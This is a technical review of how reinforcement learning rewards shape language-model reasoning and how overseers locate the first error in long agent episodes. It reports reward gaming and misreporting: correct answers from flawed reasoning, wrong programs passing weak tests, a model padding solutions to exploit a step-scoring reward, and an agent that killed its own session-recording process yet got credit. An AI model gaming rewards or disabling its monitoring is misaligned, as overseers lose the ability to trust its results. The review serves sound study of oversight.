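Zhang conjectures that compute is better used on many attempts with crude credit assignment for short reasoning tasks, and on fewer attempts with precise credit assignment for long agent tasks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) partly supports this by comparing GRPO with PPO, which also trains a *critic*, a second network that predicts the value of each state. PPO does better when each update uses few samples. GRPO catches up with larger batches, but the batch it needs grows with the length of the task. Even counting the compute used to train the critic, PPO does better on small compute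 budgets, while on large ones GRPO matches it with less compute. In runs with agents working in a terminal, generating the attempts took about 80 per cent of GRPO's computing time, not counting sandboxes and tools. When attempts take that much computing time, there is a strong case for using more compute to learn from each one.

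## Do correct final answers reinforce wrong reasoning?

A *flawed success* is an episode that passes its final check although at least one step is wrong. When an answer passes, GRPO makes every token in it more likely, including the tokens of any wrong step. But the same wrong step also appears in episodes that fail, and those episodes make it less likely. Over many samples, the step becomes more common only if the episodes that contain it pass more often than the policy's average on that task.

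### A shortcut that gains before it loses

Suppose a model has three approaches to a problem, and each sample uses one of them.

| Approach | Share of samples | Pass rate | Average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid method | 20% | 80% | +0.62 |
| Shortcut | 50% | 60% | +0.22 |
| Confusion | 30% | 10% | −0.78 |

The overall pass rate starts at 49 per cent, so a shortcut attempt gets an advantage of about +1.02 if it passes and −0.98 if it fails. The shortcut passes 60 per cent of the time, so training initially makes it more common. But the valid method grows faster and confused attempts become rarer, which raises the overall pass rate. Once that rate exceeds 60 per cent, the shortcut is below average and becomes less common.

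The next table shows a simple model in which each approach's share changes at a relative rate equal to its pass rate minus the overall pass rate, with time in arbitrary units. In the last column, every pass by the shortcut or by confusion counts as a flawed success.

| Time | Valid method | Shortcut | Confusion | Overall pass rate | Flawed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 49% | 67% |
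| 1.9 | 32% | 55% | 13% | 60% | 57% |
| 4.6 | 49% | 49% | 3% | 68% | 43% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 0.1% | 75% | 20% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 79% | 3% |

The shortcut takes about ten times as long to fall below 5 per cent as it took to peak, so if training stops early, the model can have a good pass rate and still use the shortcut. The share of passes with flawed reasoning falls from the start, even while the model is using the shortcut more often.

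If the shortcut passes as often as the valid method, 80 per cent of the time, outcome rewards never remove it. Training eliminates confused attempts, but the shortcut and the valid method keep their original ratio of five to two, apart from random drift, so 71 per cent of samples end up using the shortcut. Outcome rewards also don't remove a careless step that the model always notices and repairs. If the shortcut passes more often than the valid method, training eliminates the valid method instead.

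Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version with two groups. Let p be the share of samples with sound reasoning, α their pass rate, β the pass rate of the other samples, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning}.$$

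Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely whenever α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues expect this to be the normal case, because pretraining gives a model a strong tendency to reason logically. They acknowledge exceptions, in which a bias from pretraining happens to lead to right answers and training reinforces it.

The theorem applies to unsound reasoning on average, so some kinds of unsound reasoning can still be reinforced. In the example, α is 80 per cent and β is 41 per cent, so unsound samples get −0.16 on average, but that average combines a positive value for a shortcut with a large negative value for confusion. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but in the example it rises towards 60 per cent because confusion disappears first, which halves the gap between α and β.

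### What happens to reasoning during training

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and human raters who checked each step. A model trained on final answers and one trained to imitate human solutions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent of the time, but their reasoning differed more. Among models that learned from final answers and saw only five worked examples, the best had at least one wrong step in 12.4 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for a model trained with human step labels.

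Much of that gap closed, to 5.5 per cent, when the model trained on scores from a second network that had learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right. The second network's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. Presumably, spotting bad steps is an easier way to predict success than working out the answer.

More recent figures for mathematics suggest that outcome training can reduce flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to audit 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, and Claude marked the reasoning as flawed in 26 per cent of the correct answers. After GRPO training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8 per cent of correct answers to test problems. The first figure describes the model before training, although the paper uses it to argue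 that outcome rewards reinforce flawed reasoning. The two audits are separate, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign of an increase.

Wen and colleagues tested their theory on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, the base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. When a problem counted as solved if any of up to 1,024 attempts gave the correct answer, the base model caught up with the trained one. This standard is lenient, because random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time. When an attempt counted only if a judge model also accepted its reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 problems, regardless of the number of attempts. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent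 on a third, which includes many physics problems.

In the paper's own training run, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy also rose faster than the soundness of the reasoning.

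Results on logic puzzles look much worse. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA, where a model reads a short story with facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true or false. On the hard problems, outcome rewards raised the share of correct answers from 46 to 91 per cent. The share of attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, rose only from 9 to 22 per cent.

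Flawed successes therefore rose from 37 to 69 in every 100 attempts, while their share of all correct answers fell slightly, from 80 to 76 per cent. This resembles the early phase of the three-strategy example, where the shortcut spreads while the flawed share of passes falls. Training made the problem worse if measured by the number of flawed successes, but slightly better if measured by their share of correct answers. In one typical error, the model treated "not self-centered" as meaning "selfless". In another, it concluded that a motivated person had overcome a challenge, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the rules.

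### How easily a wrong path reaches the right answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the mismatch between answers and reasoning on two tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the mismatch was "extremely low" for every model they tried. In the other task, models compared two replies to a user, wrote a critique and picked the better reply. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a model choosing between two replies is right half the time even with no good reason for its choice.

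To see how strong this effect can be, suppose sound reasoning reaches the correct answer 95 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning picks an answer at random. The table gives the share of correct answers that come from unsound reasoning.

| Possible answers | Sound reasoning in 50% of samples | Sound reasoning in 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 83% |
| 5 | 17% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

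(Part of the difference between the two tasks may come from the standard. For critiques, Wang and colleagues measured similarity to a human critique, so a model that raised a different but valid point could count as flawed.)

A question's difficulty matters as well as its number of options. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, sampled 32 answers per question on a set of five-option mathematics questions. When only a few of the 32 were correct, the model had rarely produced even one solution with sound reasoning. GRPO gives a correct answer its largest advantage in these groups, up to +5.6 when only one of the 32 is correct. If all 32 answers are guesses, the negative advantages of the wrong answers cancel this on average, so the main harm is noise in the updates. Still, fine-tuning on correct answers to such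 questions improved accuracy less than fine-tuning on answers to moderately hard ones.

Multiple-choice questions are popular because they are easy to check, including in fields where the reasoning is important. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used them to train a medical model with GRPO and warned that a model can reach the correct option through incorrect reasoning.

A large number of possible answers doesn't help if the model already knows the right one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied Qwen3-4B-Base after outcome training. Four human annotators sorted the flaws they found in correct solutions into six kinds:

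| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | The right result appears after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
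| Harmless error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value counts | 15 |

To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer without any working and listed its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of problems with other flaws. They think answers memorised during pretraining probably contribute to these steps. If a model remembers the answer, it can get it right whatever reasoning it writes first, so outcome rewards can't remove bad reasoning in that case.

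They also picked 32 problems for which all the correct answers they had from the small model relied on flawed reasoning, and tested larger models from 2025 on them. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the problems were chosen to be hard to solve with sound reasoning, these figures provide little evidence about the rates on ordinary problems.

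The number of possible answers doesn't fully explain how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Chen and colleagues also used puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. There are four possible answers with two people and 256 with eight. After outcome training, 35 per cent of correct answers to the two-person puzzles had flawed reasoning, compared with 49 per cent for the eight-person puzzles. Longer solutions probably have more room for mistakes that don't change the result.

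### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

For code, a test suite can accept a wrong program, and a fixed suite will accept that program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much harm this does, with its main analyses registered in advance. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short programming tasks, with five runs of 400 steps for each of two reward schemes. One scheme used the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

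The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.2 points better on new tasks. The 95 per cent upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. An audit of all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong.

Zhang finds the evidence more "consistent with selection" than with the model learning to exploit gaps in the tests. On this reading, the weak tests rewarded mistakes that the model was already making. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs started at its long-run level and didn't grow, and untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. This part of the study was exploratory. A wrong program that always passes is another shortcut that does as well as the valid method, so one would expect it to survive training.

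The false rewards were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where the false rewards later appeared. A trainer could use it to decide which tests to improve first. However, the models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and a larger model or longer training might produce exploits that never appeared here and make them common.

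### Scoring the path as well as the answer

A model can learn to exploit a process reward added to correct this problem. Ye and colleagues used a process reward model, a network trained to grade steps, and added its average score for an answer's steps to the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write long, repetitive solutions, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for plain GRPO.

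The PROF method uses step scores only to choose which answers to train on. It samples more answers than it needs and keeps the correct ones with the highest average step scores, along with enough incorrect ones for a balanced mix. It then runs GRPO on these answers with the usual outcome reward. This raised accuracy to 51.7 per cent and reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 8 to 6 per cent.

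Step scores are a fairly weak filter. In the audit of the untrained model, removing the lower-ranked half of the correct answers removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with about 50 per cent for a random cut. This reduced the share of correct answers with flaws from 26 per cent to about 18 per cent. The step scores still affect which answers the model learns from, so filtering weakens the incentive to write for high step scores but doesn't remove it.

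A stricter option is to check the logic formally. Chen and colleagues had their model write each step twice, once in ordinary language and once as a structured record of the premises, the rule and the conclusion. A theorem prover then checked the records. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if every step passed and 0.3 otherwise. On the hard ProverQA problems, accuracy was 93 per cent, slightly higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the share of attempts that were both correct and sound rose from 22 to 76 per cent. One reason this share isn't higher is that the records may leave out some of what the model writes in ordinary language. The method also needs problems that translate easily into formal logic.

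Mang and colleagues use a *rubric reward* for more ordinary mathematics: a model grades the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts was 63 per cent with rubric rewards, up from 27 per cent with outcome rewards, and miracle steps were 71 per cent less common. When a model compares two replies, Wang and colleagues give it a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as a human one and its choice is right. This led to better choices than outcome rewards alone.

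Schumann and Riezler reduce the weight of correct answers to questions that the model probably can't solve, using the probability that its true pass rate is better than guessing. With five options and 32 samples, that probability is about 8 per cent after three correct answers and 99 per cent after twelve. Models trained this way gave more correct answers, and their reasoning was sound more often. The method takes little compute, but because it doesn't examine the reasoning, it can't detect a shortcut that works most of the time.

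### How reliable are the judges?

Nearly all of these measurements rely on a model to classify reasoning as sound or unsound. Human ratings aren't a firm standard either. The 2022 study's figure of 12.4 per cent is an average over raters. It would be 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8 per cent if one was enough.

Wang and colleagues tested model judges on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. When asked directly whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time, GPT-5 mini 49 per cent and GPT-4o mini 27 per cent, which is worse than chance. When the same models instead compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique, they were right 92, 86 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively. A reference solution may similarly help model judges in mathematics.

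Chen and colleagues checked 20 of their judge's verdicts by hand. All ten on the outcome-trained model were right, and on the other model the judge was slightly too strict in two cases. Ten correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with an error rate as high as about 26 per cent, but even that couldn't explain the difference between 22 and 76 per cent. The difference between 8 and 6 per cent for PROF is much less certain. PROF's solutions are also more detailed, and if detail alone makes the judge flag fewer sound solutions, that could account for the whole improvement.

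Wen and colleagues ran their judge several times, which removes some of its random errors but not the ones it makes every time. They reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if any, most or all of the verdicts were positive, and the trained model kept its lead on AIME under all three.

A judge may be especially bad at recognising its own mistakes. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two leading models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs when these had passed the weak tests. Even the better judge did far worse on these programs than on a weaker model's errors. If this holds more generally, measured rates of flawed reasoning will be least reliable for the strongest models.

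## Can an overseer find the first error in a long episode, and what does that add?

An overseer who finds a flaw in an episode may also be able to point to the step where it occurs. A *first-error label* marks the earliest wrong step, which can give a learner much more information than a verdict on the whole episode. The best models now find that step most of the time in short mathematical solutions, but they usually miss it in long agent episodes, where people often disagree about which step it is.

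### Which error counts

Suppose a planning model and a coding model work together to fix how a program handles dates. According to the bug report, all times are in UTC, the world's standard time. The episode lasts 100 steps and fails.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting it have saved the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The coder edits the wrong file, then undoes the edit at step 20 | No |
| 31 | The planner tells the coder to treat all times as local | Yes |
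| 45 | The coder writes the conversion as instructed | Yes |
| 90 | A test fails, and the coder dismisses it and later submits | Yes |

The *first mistake* is at step 12. A *decisive error* is one whose correction would have made the episode succeed, so steps 31, 45 and 90 all qualify. The *root cause* is step 31, because the lasting error began there and the coder only acts on it at step 45.

Benchmarks differ in which of these they use. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, use the first mistake. A step counts as a mistake if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last condition would exclude step 12, because the agent recovered. In practice they also count mistakes from which the agent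 recovers, since agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, look for the earliest decisive error. They call an error decisive if the episode would succeed once that action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept, and the rest unfolds correctly. By this definition alone, a mistake the agent later repaired could also count, because correcting it and letting the rest go correctly would lead to success. In practice, annotators exclude such mistakes. A stricter test would measure the wrong step's credit by restarting the agent many times with and without the correction.

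*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the root cause, defined as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error nobody repairs by the end of the episode. In one episode, a travel-planning agent records nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrects a different budget mistake but not the lodging total. The answer key lists the root cause as step 73, the first of five such records in a single output. The agent finally chose the property recorded at step 74, but a judge that answered 74 would score zero for an exact match.

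Agents repair their errors often enough for these differences to matter. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed episodes and found 381 wrong steps, or nearly eight per episode. Setting aside the one critical error in each episode, agents later repaired 62 per cent of the other wrong steps, 31 per cent persisted to the end, and the rest had no effect. Some failures build up gradually, with no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues put 43 per cent of failed runs in this group.

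### What the label tells a learner

If the first-error label is step 31, steps 1 to 30 are acceptable, step 31 is wrong, and nobody has judged steps 32 to 100. An episode of H steps has H + 1 possible labels, including "no error", so for 100 steps the label carries at most

$$\log_2 101\approx 6.7\ \text{bits},$$

compared with at most one bit for a verdict. It carries less when some labels are more likely than others. If half of all episodes have no error, and first errors in the other half are equally likely at every step, the label carries $1+\tfrac12\log_2 100$, or about 4.3 bits.

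Stopping at the first error saves the overseer work. Later steps are also often hard to judge, since an agent may reason sensibly from a false premise. Errors also tend to follow one another. In the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40 per cent of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3 per cent of steps after a correct one.

With this label, a learner could penalise only step 31 instead of the whole failed episode. But the label doesn't replace the advantage, because a step can be acceptable without being useful.

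It also matters here whether the overseer labels the first mistake or the root cause. In the date example, labeling only the first mistake, the detour at step 12, leaves the step that ruined the episode unjudged, while labeling only the root cause, step 31, doesn't discourage the detour.

First-error labels can also reveal errors in episodes scored as successes. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that killed the process recording its own session and still got credit for solving the task.

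### Searching by halving

An overseer may be able to find the first error without reading every step. Suppose they can judge from the episode up to any given step whether the work is already broken. In a 120-step episode, they would first check the work after step 60. If it is broken, the first error is in steps 1 to 60; otherwise it is in steps 61 to 120. Each check halves the number of candidate steps, and seven checks are enough because $2^7=128$ is greater than 120.

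Halving relies on broken work staying broken. In the date example, a wrong edit breaks the work at step 12, the coder undoes it at step 20, and the work breaks again at step 31. Checks after steps 50, 25, 37, 31, 28, 29 and 30 lead to step 31 and miss the first mistake. If the coder had undone the edit at step 28 instead, the check after step 25 would have found broken work, and the search would have ended at step 12. Halving still finds a step where sound work became broken, but which one depends on where the checks fall.

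The overseer must also recognise broken work. Tests on the files alone would show no damage from the planner's instruction until step 45. Even in a good episode, the original bug remains until the agent fixes it, so a failing test halfway through may only mean that the work is unfinished. Finally, if each of the seven checks is right 90 per cent of the time, all seven are right only 48 per cent of the time.

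Models have so far done poorly at finding the first error in a long episode. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search logs by repeated halving, it found the exact root cause in 3.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.6 per cent when it read the whole log at once. A judge that chose the correct half about 62 per cent of the time would score 3.4 per cent after seven halvings. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on a subset of 200 episodes, found the root cause in 15.5 per cent by halving and 17 per cent by reading the whole log.

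### From mathematics to agents

PRM800K, an influential early example of first-error labelling, is a collection of human step labels for mathematical solutions that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. Annotators labelled each solution only up to its first error. Locating that error takes little extra work if annotators already have to judge whether the whole solution is sound, because they must find an error to reject it. If an automatic check of the final answer already decides whether to accept the solution, all the work of finding the first error is extra.

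ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same target. A model reads a solution and names the first wrong step or answers that there is none. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 out of 100, while a model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.

Scores on agent episodes are much lower. The table gives the share of failed episodes in which the best method found the exact step. Who&When is a 2025 benchmark of teams of agents, and its scores here come from the comparison by Qi and colleagues, who built TrajErrBench. Scores for Traverse, the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, are the best of six general-purpose models.

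| Benchmark | Target | Failed episodes | Average steps | Best exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Decisive error | 126 | 9 | 48% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Decisive error | 58 | 52 | 28% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | Decisive error | 400 | 29 | 53% |
| TrajErrBench, software | Decisive error | 86 | 120 | 24% |
| LongRCA Bench | Root cause | 1,140 | 156 | 24% |
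| Traverse, software | First mistake | 306 | 28 | 27% |
| Traverse, terminal tasks | First mistake | 541 | 35 | 32% |
| Traverse, science | First mistake | 38 | 12 | 63% |

Scores are generally lower on longer episodes, although the tasks also differ. An exact match is also a strict standard. On the software episodes in Traverse, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 22 per cent of the time but came within three steps 49 per cent of the time. An overseer who assumed the error was within three steps of the model's answer would read seven steps instead of 28.

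Human agreement on the position of the error varies widely. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, is 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software in TrajErrBench, and 0.73 in Traverse. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators chose the same step in only 40 per cent of pairs. In 38 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart, so most disagreements were large. If each annotator finds the right step with probability q and otherwise picks a more or less random one, two of them agree about q² of the time, so q is about 63 per cent. By that rough estimate, the best method's 24 per cent is well below one person's accuracy, but 100 per cent isn't a realistic standard.

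Errors that researchers plant are far easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method on labelled failures, using mainly the words and word fragments in each step. It found 91 per cent of planted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27 per cent of natural ones in another benchmark, TraceElephant. The episodes with planted errors are much shorter, which explains part of the gap. The planted steps may also be worded differently from the steps around them, since a method that relies mainly on wording finds them so often.

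Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting that an episode contains a mistake is much easier than locating the mistake. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged episodes that are flawed with the share of flawed episodes that are caught. The best F1 on terminal tasks is 88 per cent, but a judge that flagged every episode would score 86 per cent because three-quarters of them are flawed. On the software episodes, the best score is 70 per cent, and flagging every episode would score 68. The lead is large only on the science episodes, at 80 per cent against 54.

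### When a model helps to write the labels

For the science episodes in Traverse, the annotation screen showed suggestions from model judges. The instructions described these as non-authoritative and told annotators to verify each step themselves. Shared suggestions can still raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Suppose two annotators would choose the same step in half of the episodes without suggestions. If both accept the suggestion in the same 40 per cent of episodes and still agree on half of the rest, they will agree in 70 per cent overall.

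Suggestions written by a model can also favour a tested model that makes the same mistakes. In Traverse, the highest scores are on the science episodes, but these are also by far the shortest, so it is unclear from the scores how much the suggestions contributed.

In LongRCA Bench, annotators used summaries written by a DeepSeek model to navigate the long logs. The summaries described what happened and didn't judge the root cause. Describing events is less risky than suggesting an answer, though a summary can still draw attention away from a step it leaves out. The annotators had to support each label with evidence from the original log.

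### Learning to locate errors from outcomes

Models can learn to locate errors without step labels, at least in mathematics. In Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that last prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote, including the step labels. After training on 3,200 solutions with only outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The 2022 study of school word problems had found a similar effect.

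On agent episodes the same model improved much less, finding the first error 49.1 per cent of the time, up from 43.7. Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much the written reasoning Z must reveal about the true step labels Y:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the model starts to reason, when it has only its internal representation R of the solution. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin flip (1 bit) and the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about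 those labels. In agent tasks, an episode may fail because of something other than the agent's actions, so the step labels leave more uncertainty about the outcome. If they leave 0.5 bits, the lower bound falls to 0.03 bits.

But the bound is at most one bit, and locating an error among 100 steps can take more than six. Reasoning could therefore satisfy the bound by establishing only that some step was wrong. The evidence that TIPS finds the right step has to come from the experiments, and one model in them showed this kind of failure. That model, which had little prior training in step-by-step checking, got steadily better at predicting outcomes, while its score for locating errors peaked early and then fell.

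*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses only failed episodes. Its method, SOAP, feeds every step to a language model and records the model's internal representation of that step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed episodes, so the common patterns in these representations mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. A step that poorly matches a chosen set of these patterns gets a high suspicion score S.

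The most suspicious step is often only a symptom. In one episode, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends later steps on recovery attempts that go wrong again. SOAP therefore passes suspicion back to earlier steps:

$$\tilde S_i=S_i+\gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the average suspicion of later steps, weighted by how much attention the language model pays to step i when it reads them, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Say the wrong click scores 1.0 and a later retry 1.6, and the steps that depend on them average 1.5 and 0.5. With γ = 0.8, the click rises to 2.2 and the retry only to 2.0, so SOAP picks the click.

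It found the decisive step in 48 per cent of the automatically built Who&When episodes it was tested on and 34 per cent of the hand-built ones, though the hand-built test set has only about 29 episodes. It still relied on some step labels, because the researchers used labels for a fifth of the episodes to choose γ and other settings.

### Does locating errors make better agents?

Qi and colleagues gave an agent TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis of each failed attempt and let it try again. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78 to 89 per cent. Asking the same diagnostic model for the critical step and advice gave 87 per cent, and a second attempt without any advice would presumably also have solved some tasks. In a harder test, the agent received advice from earlier failures on other tasks. TRAJDEBUG's advice raised success by between 4.5 and 6.6 points, while the effect of the simpler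 diagnosis ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4. The test sets were small, and the 4.5 points correspond to three more successes in 67 software tasks.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion weights, on 1,904 episodes with a label for every step. They multiplied its accuracy on right steps by its accuracy on wrong steps to get the main reward, and added a smaller reward for a correct verdict. Calling every step right therefore scores zero for the steps of a flawed episode, whereas averaging the two accuracies would give it half marks. Scout located errors better than much larger general-purpose models. When it chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 82 to 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Scout ranks attempts by how likely each is to be correct as a whole, so the gain suggests that step labels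 help to train a judge of whole episodes, but doesn't measure the value of knowing where the error is.

Fan and colleagues come closer to comparing step labels with outcome labels. On a model with 4 billion weights, training on step labels estimated from restarts gave 61.7 on ProcessBench, while two methods that infer step scores from 197,000 outcome labels gave 45.3 and 41.5. TIPS, which has the judge write out its reasoning, reached 77.7 on the same model with 3,200 outcome labels, so the written reasoning seems to have mattered more than the kind of label.

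None of these comparisons equalizes labelling effort, and all of them train judges instead of agents. A direct test would train two copies of one agent, one on verdicts and the other on first-error labels, with the same number of expert hours spent on each set of labels. The result would probably depend on how often agents repair their mistakes, because a first error that is later repaired may do no lasting harm.

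## How should scarce expert time be spent on long agent episodes?

Suppose an overseer has 100 hours of expert time and plenty of recorded 100-step episodes. If a verdict takes 15 minutes and a first-error label takes an hour, that time is enough for either 400 verdicts or 100 labels. A verdict carries at most one bit and a first-error label at most 6.7, so 400 verdicts give at most 400 bits and 100 labels give at most about 670.

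The labels stay ahead only if each takes less than 6.7 times as long as a verdict, or under 100 minutes here. Mistakes can also put verdicts ahead. The table assumes that verdicts are wrong equally often for good and bad episodes, and that an annotator who misses the right label picks one of the other 100 at random. The 63 per cent is the earlier rough estimate of one person's accuracy in LongRCA Bench.

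| Time per verdict | Time per label | Correct verdicts | Correct labels | Bits from verdicts | Bits from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 400 | 670 |
| 15 min | 2 hours | 100% | 100% | 400 | 330 |
| 15 min | 1 hour | 90% | 63% | 210 | 320 |
| 15 min | 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 210 | 170 |
| 5 min | 1 hour | 90% | 63% | 640 | 320 |

These are upper limits, which each kind of feedback reaches only with its most informative mix of episodes. If half of the episodes contain no error, 100 perfect labels carry at most 430 bits, barely more than the verdicts. On the other hand, if automatic tests already give a reliable verdict, an expert's verdict adds nothing, while locating the error in a failed episode can still add 6.6 bits. (Bits also ignore how much an error matters.)

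### How long reviews take

Measured times make first-error labels look less favorable than the assumed hour does. According to *MAADBench* (2026), the Who&When annotators spent 84.3 hours on 184 episodes, or 27 minutes each. Those episodes average only about 23 steps, so the rate is 1.2 minutes per step. For *TRAIL* (2025), experts marked every error in a set of agent records. Annotation took 30 minutes per episode on research questions and 40 on software tasks, and four rounds of checking raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The episodes that reviewers rechecked averaged 21 steps for research questions and 15 for software tasks. If they were typical, annotation alone took 1.4 and 2.7 minutes per step, respectively.

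At these rates, a 100-step episode takes two to four and a half hours to label, so 100 hours yield only 22 to 50 labels, which carry at most 150 to 330 bits in total. An annotator who stops at the first error would need less time.

None of these projects measured how long an expert takes to give only a verdict, and 15 minutes may not be enough. Failed episodes in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which would take over three hours to read at ordinary speed. An expert can check the final answer without reading the whole episode, but can't vouch for how the agent reached it.

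Many projects therefore have a model read the episode before the expert does. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers who received a model's assessment of each industrial workflow took 8 to 12 minutes per episode. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding episodes with over 63,000 steps in total, too many to annotate entirely by hand at a reasonable cost. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people read every failed episode and finalised the labels. The two agreed closely (kappa between 0.78 and 0.94), though starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement.

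### What wrong verdicts do to learning

Suppose a bad episode passes at rate a and a good one fails at rate b. If p is the true share of good episodes, the share that passes is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

Every difference in p is therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, policies that truly succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time pass 52 and 38 per cent of the time, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 14. The noise in each verdict stays about the same, so detecting the gap takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many episodes, which here is 1/0.7², or about twice as many.

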